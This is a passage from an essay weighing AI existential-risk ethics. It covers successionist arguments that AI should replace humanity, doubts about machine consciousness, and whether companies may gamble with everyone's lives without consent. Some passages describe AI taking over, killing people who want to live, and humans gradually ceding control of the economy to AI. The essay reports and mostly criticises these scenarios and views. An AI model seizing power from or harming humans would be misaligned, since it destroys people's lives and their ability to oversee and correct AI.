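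This is a good reason to distrust the method for tiny risks, but AI developers talk about risks of 10 percent or more. At that level, the eight billion people now alive are enough to make the stakes enormous. Häggström therefore considers it unnecessary and impractical to bring future generations into arguments about AI. They still matter in deciding how long to wait, because counting them could make it reasonable to delay for generations rather than a few years.

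*Summary* (Harris, 2023) describes the philosopher David Thorstad's challenge to the size of the stakes. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction every century forever, it can expect to survive for about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to five. An extra century is worth a lot, but far less than the billions of years in Bostrom's paper. The stakes are astronomical only if the risk eventually falls close to zero. Some people expect superintelligence to reduce it that far, but they would have to argue for that separately.

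### The case for letting AI replace us

Bostrom's 2003 paper defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that could include machines. If AI killed every human and then built a flourishing civilisation, his definition wouldn't clearly count this as an existential catastrophe. Successionists go further and think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

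In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would support us for a while and then pursue their own aims as we faded away like aged parents. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that succession is inevitable:

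- Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that either AI or people augmented by it will take over. His point about disunity is not decisive, since countries have prevented human cloning without a world government. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that succession will happen, which is no reason to welcome it.

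Sutton makes a separate argument for welcoming it. People can have children without understanding how minds work, but he expects people to understand the minds they design and be able to improve them. He sees the change from reproduction to design as one of the great stages in the history of the universe. In a talk abstract, *The future of AI*, he says people should embrace this "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

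Sutton's argument fits today's AI badly. Developers can't explain most of what happens inside their models, so they understand those models no better than parents understand a child's brain, and perhaps less well. He may be right about some future AI, but that is a reason to wait until somebody knows how to build it.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues from evolution that living things are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He says AIs are literally our descendants because they inherit our culture, and human evolution has long depended more on culture than on DNA. But by his definition a novel is also a descendant of its author, and few novelists would die to spread their books. A reader replied that people are attached to particular human beings and to humanity, and rarely care about descendants merely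 because they are descendants.

Most of what outsiders know about Google co-founder Larry Page's view comes from people who disagreed with him. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* relays physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page, at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) adds that Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans. Page may have said exactly this, but an opponent's account of a party remark is weak evidence of his considered position.

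### How common successionism is

In September 2025, Vox sent a reporter to an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her he was fine with humans not surviving, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

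This proves that some people inside the leading companies hold the view, but a symposium for successionists can't show how many do. Vox says it is not a fringe view. According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that the view's supporters are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would accept replacement by a good enough AI. All three are impressions given without a count.

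A related dispute in November 2026 was about whether humans should hand power to AI. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reported that employees close to Amodei were said to believe that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will absurd. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quoted him as saying that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

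People could lose control to AI without anybody wanting it. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, imagines a company whose AI does everything better and faster than its human managers. The owners would have a strong incentive to stop interfering, and if this happened across the economy, people would no longer run it. Ball says this is the most common vision of the future he finds in the industry, though people rarely state it aloud. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi says AI companies have no better plan, and the only alternative he considers less bad is not to build superintelligence. Neither writer is describing successionism. Someone can expect AI to take over, dislike the idea and keep building it, which is closer to fatalism.

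*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the belief might spread because people who see both the progress of AI and its dangers feel an uncomfortable tension, which they can relieve by seeing replacement as heroic or desirable. This resembles the rationalisation that psychologists found in voters and students. Such rationalisation might explain why an engineer finds successionism attractive, but it doesn't refute the arguments for it.

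### Whether the successor would be worth having

The most serious difficulty for successionists is that, by their own values, replacing humans with AI would leave nothing of value if AI has no experiences. Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks we should let AI carry the flame further if it can, but an AI without experiences could not carry it, whatever it achieved.

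Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* raises this doubt and two others. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them. A society of AIs might also lack distinct individuals and resemble a hive mind more than a nation. Finally, any AI would study physics, because physics helps with almost every goal, but it might have no use for music or curiosity about things that don't help it.

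The point about brain waves is only suggestive, since nobody knows whether consciousness requires them. A conversation can't settle the matter either, because a model trained on human writing could describe rich feelings even if it had none.

Successionists who take this uncertainty seriously should be in no hurry. *Astronomical Waste* implies that raising the chance that our successors are conscious by one percentage point is worth a delay of millions of years. Yet effective accelerationism, a movement that overlaps with successionism, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox, but someone could share that view and still oppose developing AI so quickly.

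Another objection would remain even if the successor were certain to be conscious and kind. Moravec compares humanity to parents who fade away, but in the scenarios that frighten Hubinger and Coxon, AI kills people who want to live. Children usually outlive their parents and inherit the world from them, but that doesn't give them the right to kill their parents to inherit it sooner. Patel raised a similar worry with Sutton, saying that the Nazis were human too, so kinship with our successors is no reason to trust them with power. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who holds power anyway, and that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". That may justify changing the world, but not killing people who want to live.

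Sutton said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This condition is attractive but hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever people want, it will be imposed on those who object.

*Why I am not a successionist* favors having our actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total happiness. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* replied to another critic that nobody can rule out every form of succession now, because any theory of what makes life valuable might imply that something else has more of it. That is fair, but we can forbid mass killing without ruling out every form of succession. People could gradually change themselves or have fewer children over thousands of years, without anyone being killed.

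In a 2017 blog post, Altman proposed that humans work out how to merge with AI rather than serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* objects that the rich would never let everyone else join. A biologist at the New York gathering seemed to agree that few would join, telling Vox's reporter that only a select group would make the transition. For those left out, such a merger could be as bad as being replaced.

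### Whether anyone may take the risk for everyone

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. An AI company that releases a dangerous model offers much larger benefits, but it risks billions of lives and can't calculate the odds. Unlike the driver, it also doesn't ask the people it puts at risk.

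Häggström asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he proposes a minimum of "a solid majority of the world's population". He rejects requiring informed consent from each person, as is done with patients before surgery, because if everyone had a veto, no project that affects many people could ever go ahead.

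The voters would also have to know how many risks they were accepting. Häggström points out that a 2 percent chance of extinction might seem tolerable for one model, but developers could then claim the same allowance for the next. After 35 such releases, the cumulative chance of extinction would exceed 50 percent.

A majority vote isn't really consent. If 60 percent of the world agreed to the gamble, more than three billion people would still face it against their will. Democracies let majorities impose small risks on everyone, such as from air traffic or power stations, and few people would demand a world vote over a one in a million chance of extinction. But democracies also protect minorities from the worst things a majority might do to them. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, even a solid majority may not be enough to justify the gamble.

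### Deaths from not building

Supporters of superintelligence can reply that refusing to build it also leads to deaths without anyone's consent. If it would cure ageing and most diseases, a year's delay could mean up to 62 million deaths that a successful launch would have prevented. Dying patients who want to take the chance have as little say over a ban as healthy people who fear AI have over a launch.

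This reply shows that consent alone can't settle the question. Häggström's rule makes not building the default. If 55 percent of people wanted superintelligence and he required 60 percent, the minority would block it, and some of the majority would die waiting. He can defend the default by saying that extinction is permanent, while voters could reverse a refusal the next year. But that reversal would come too late for people who died in the meantime.

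The reply is weaker as a defence of the companies. Doctors may give a willing patient an experimental drug, but not if it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone else in the hospital. The patient can consent only to the risk to himself. The other patients don't owe him their lives, and doctors who refuse him the drug didn't cause his disease. People who think that allowing a death is just as bad as causing one will reject this distinction, but they would also have to reject much of ordinary medical ethics.

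### Who could give permission

The other reply is that no institution could provide the consent Häggström wants. No world electorate exists, and many governments in the United Nations don't represent the people they govern. Children and the unborn can't vote, though on the impersonal view the unborn have the most at stake. Sutton's argument for inevitability also starts from the premise that no authority speaks for humanity.

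Bostrom's comparison with surgery doesn't justify building AI without people's consent. Doctors may operate without asking when a patient is unconscious and will soon die, but people can be asked about AI, and the average person has decades left. When pollsters have asked Americans, far more have said AI development is too fast than too slow.

AI companies already consult the public on smaller questions. Anthropic and a non-profit once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude's behaviour. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls such exercises "dressed up 'market research'", because the company decides what to do with the answers and never asks whether it should build the technology. "No one voted for this," the newsletter says, "nor would they if given the chance." The claim about how people would vote is a guess, since the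 result might depend heavily on whether they expected cures or unemployment.

Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that he would accept some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, though he said it would take years to arrange. That would leave out people in China and everyone else who lives under an unelected government, so it would fall well short of Häggström's majority, but it would come much closer than a decision by one company's board. The delay is a problem mainly for a company that intends to launch before the oversight is in place.

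Stopping a danger has usually required less agreement than creating one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and few people thought they needed the world's permission. A temporary halt to the largest AI training runs would also require less agreement, because later voters could end it. A permanent ban would be harder for governments to justify, because they would be deciding for everyone who might have benefited, including people not yet born.
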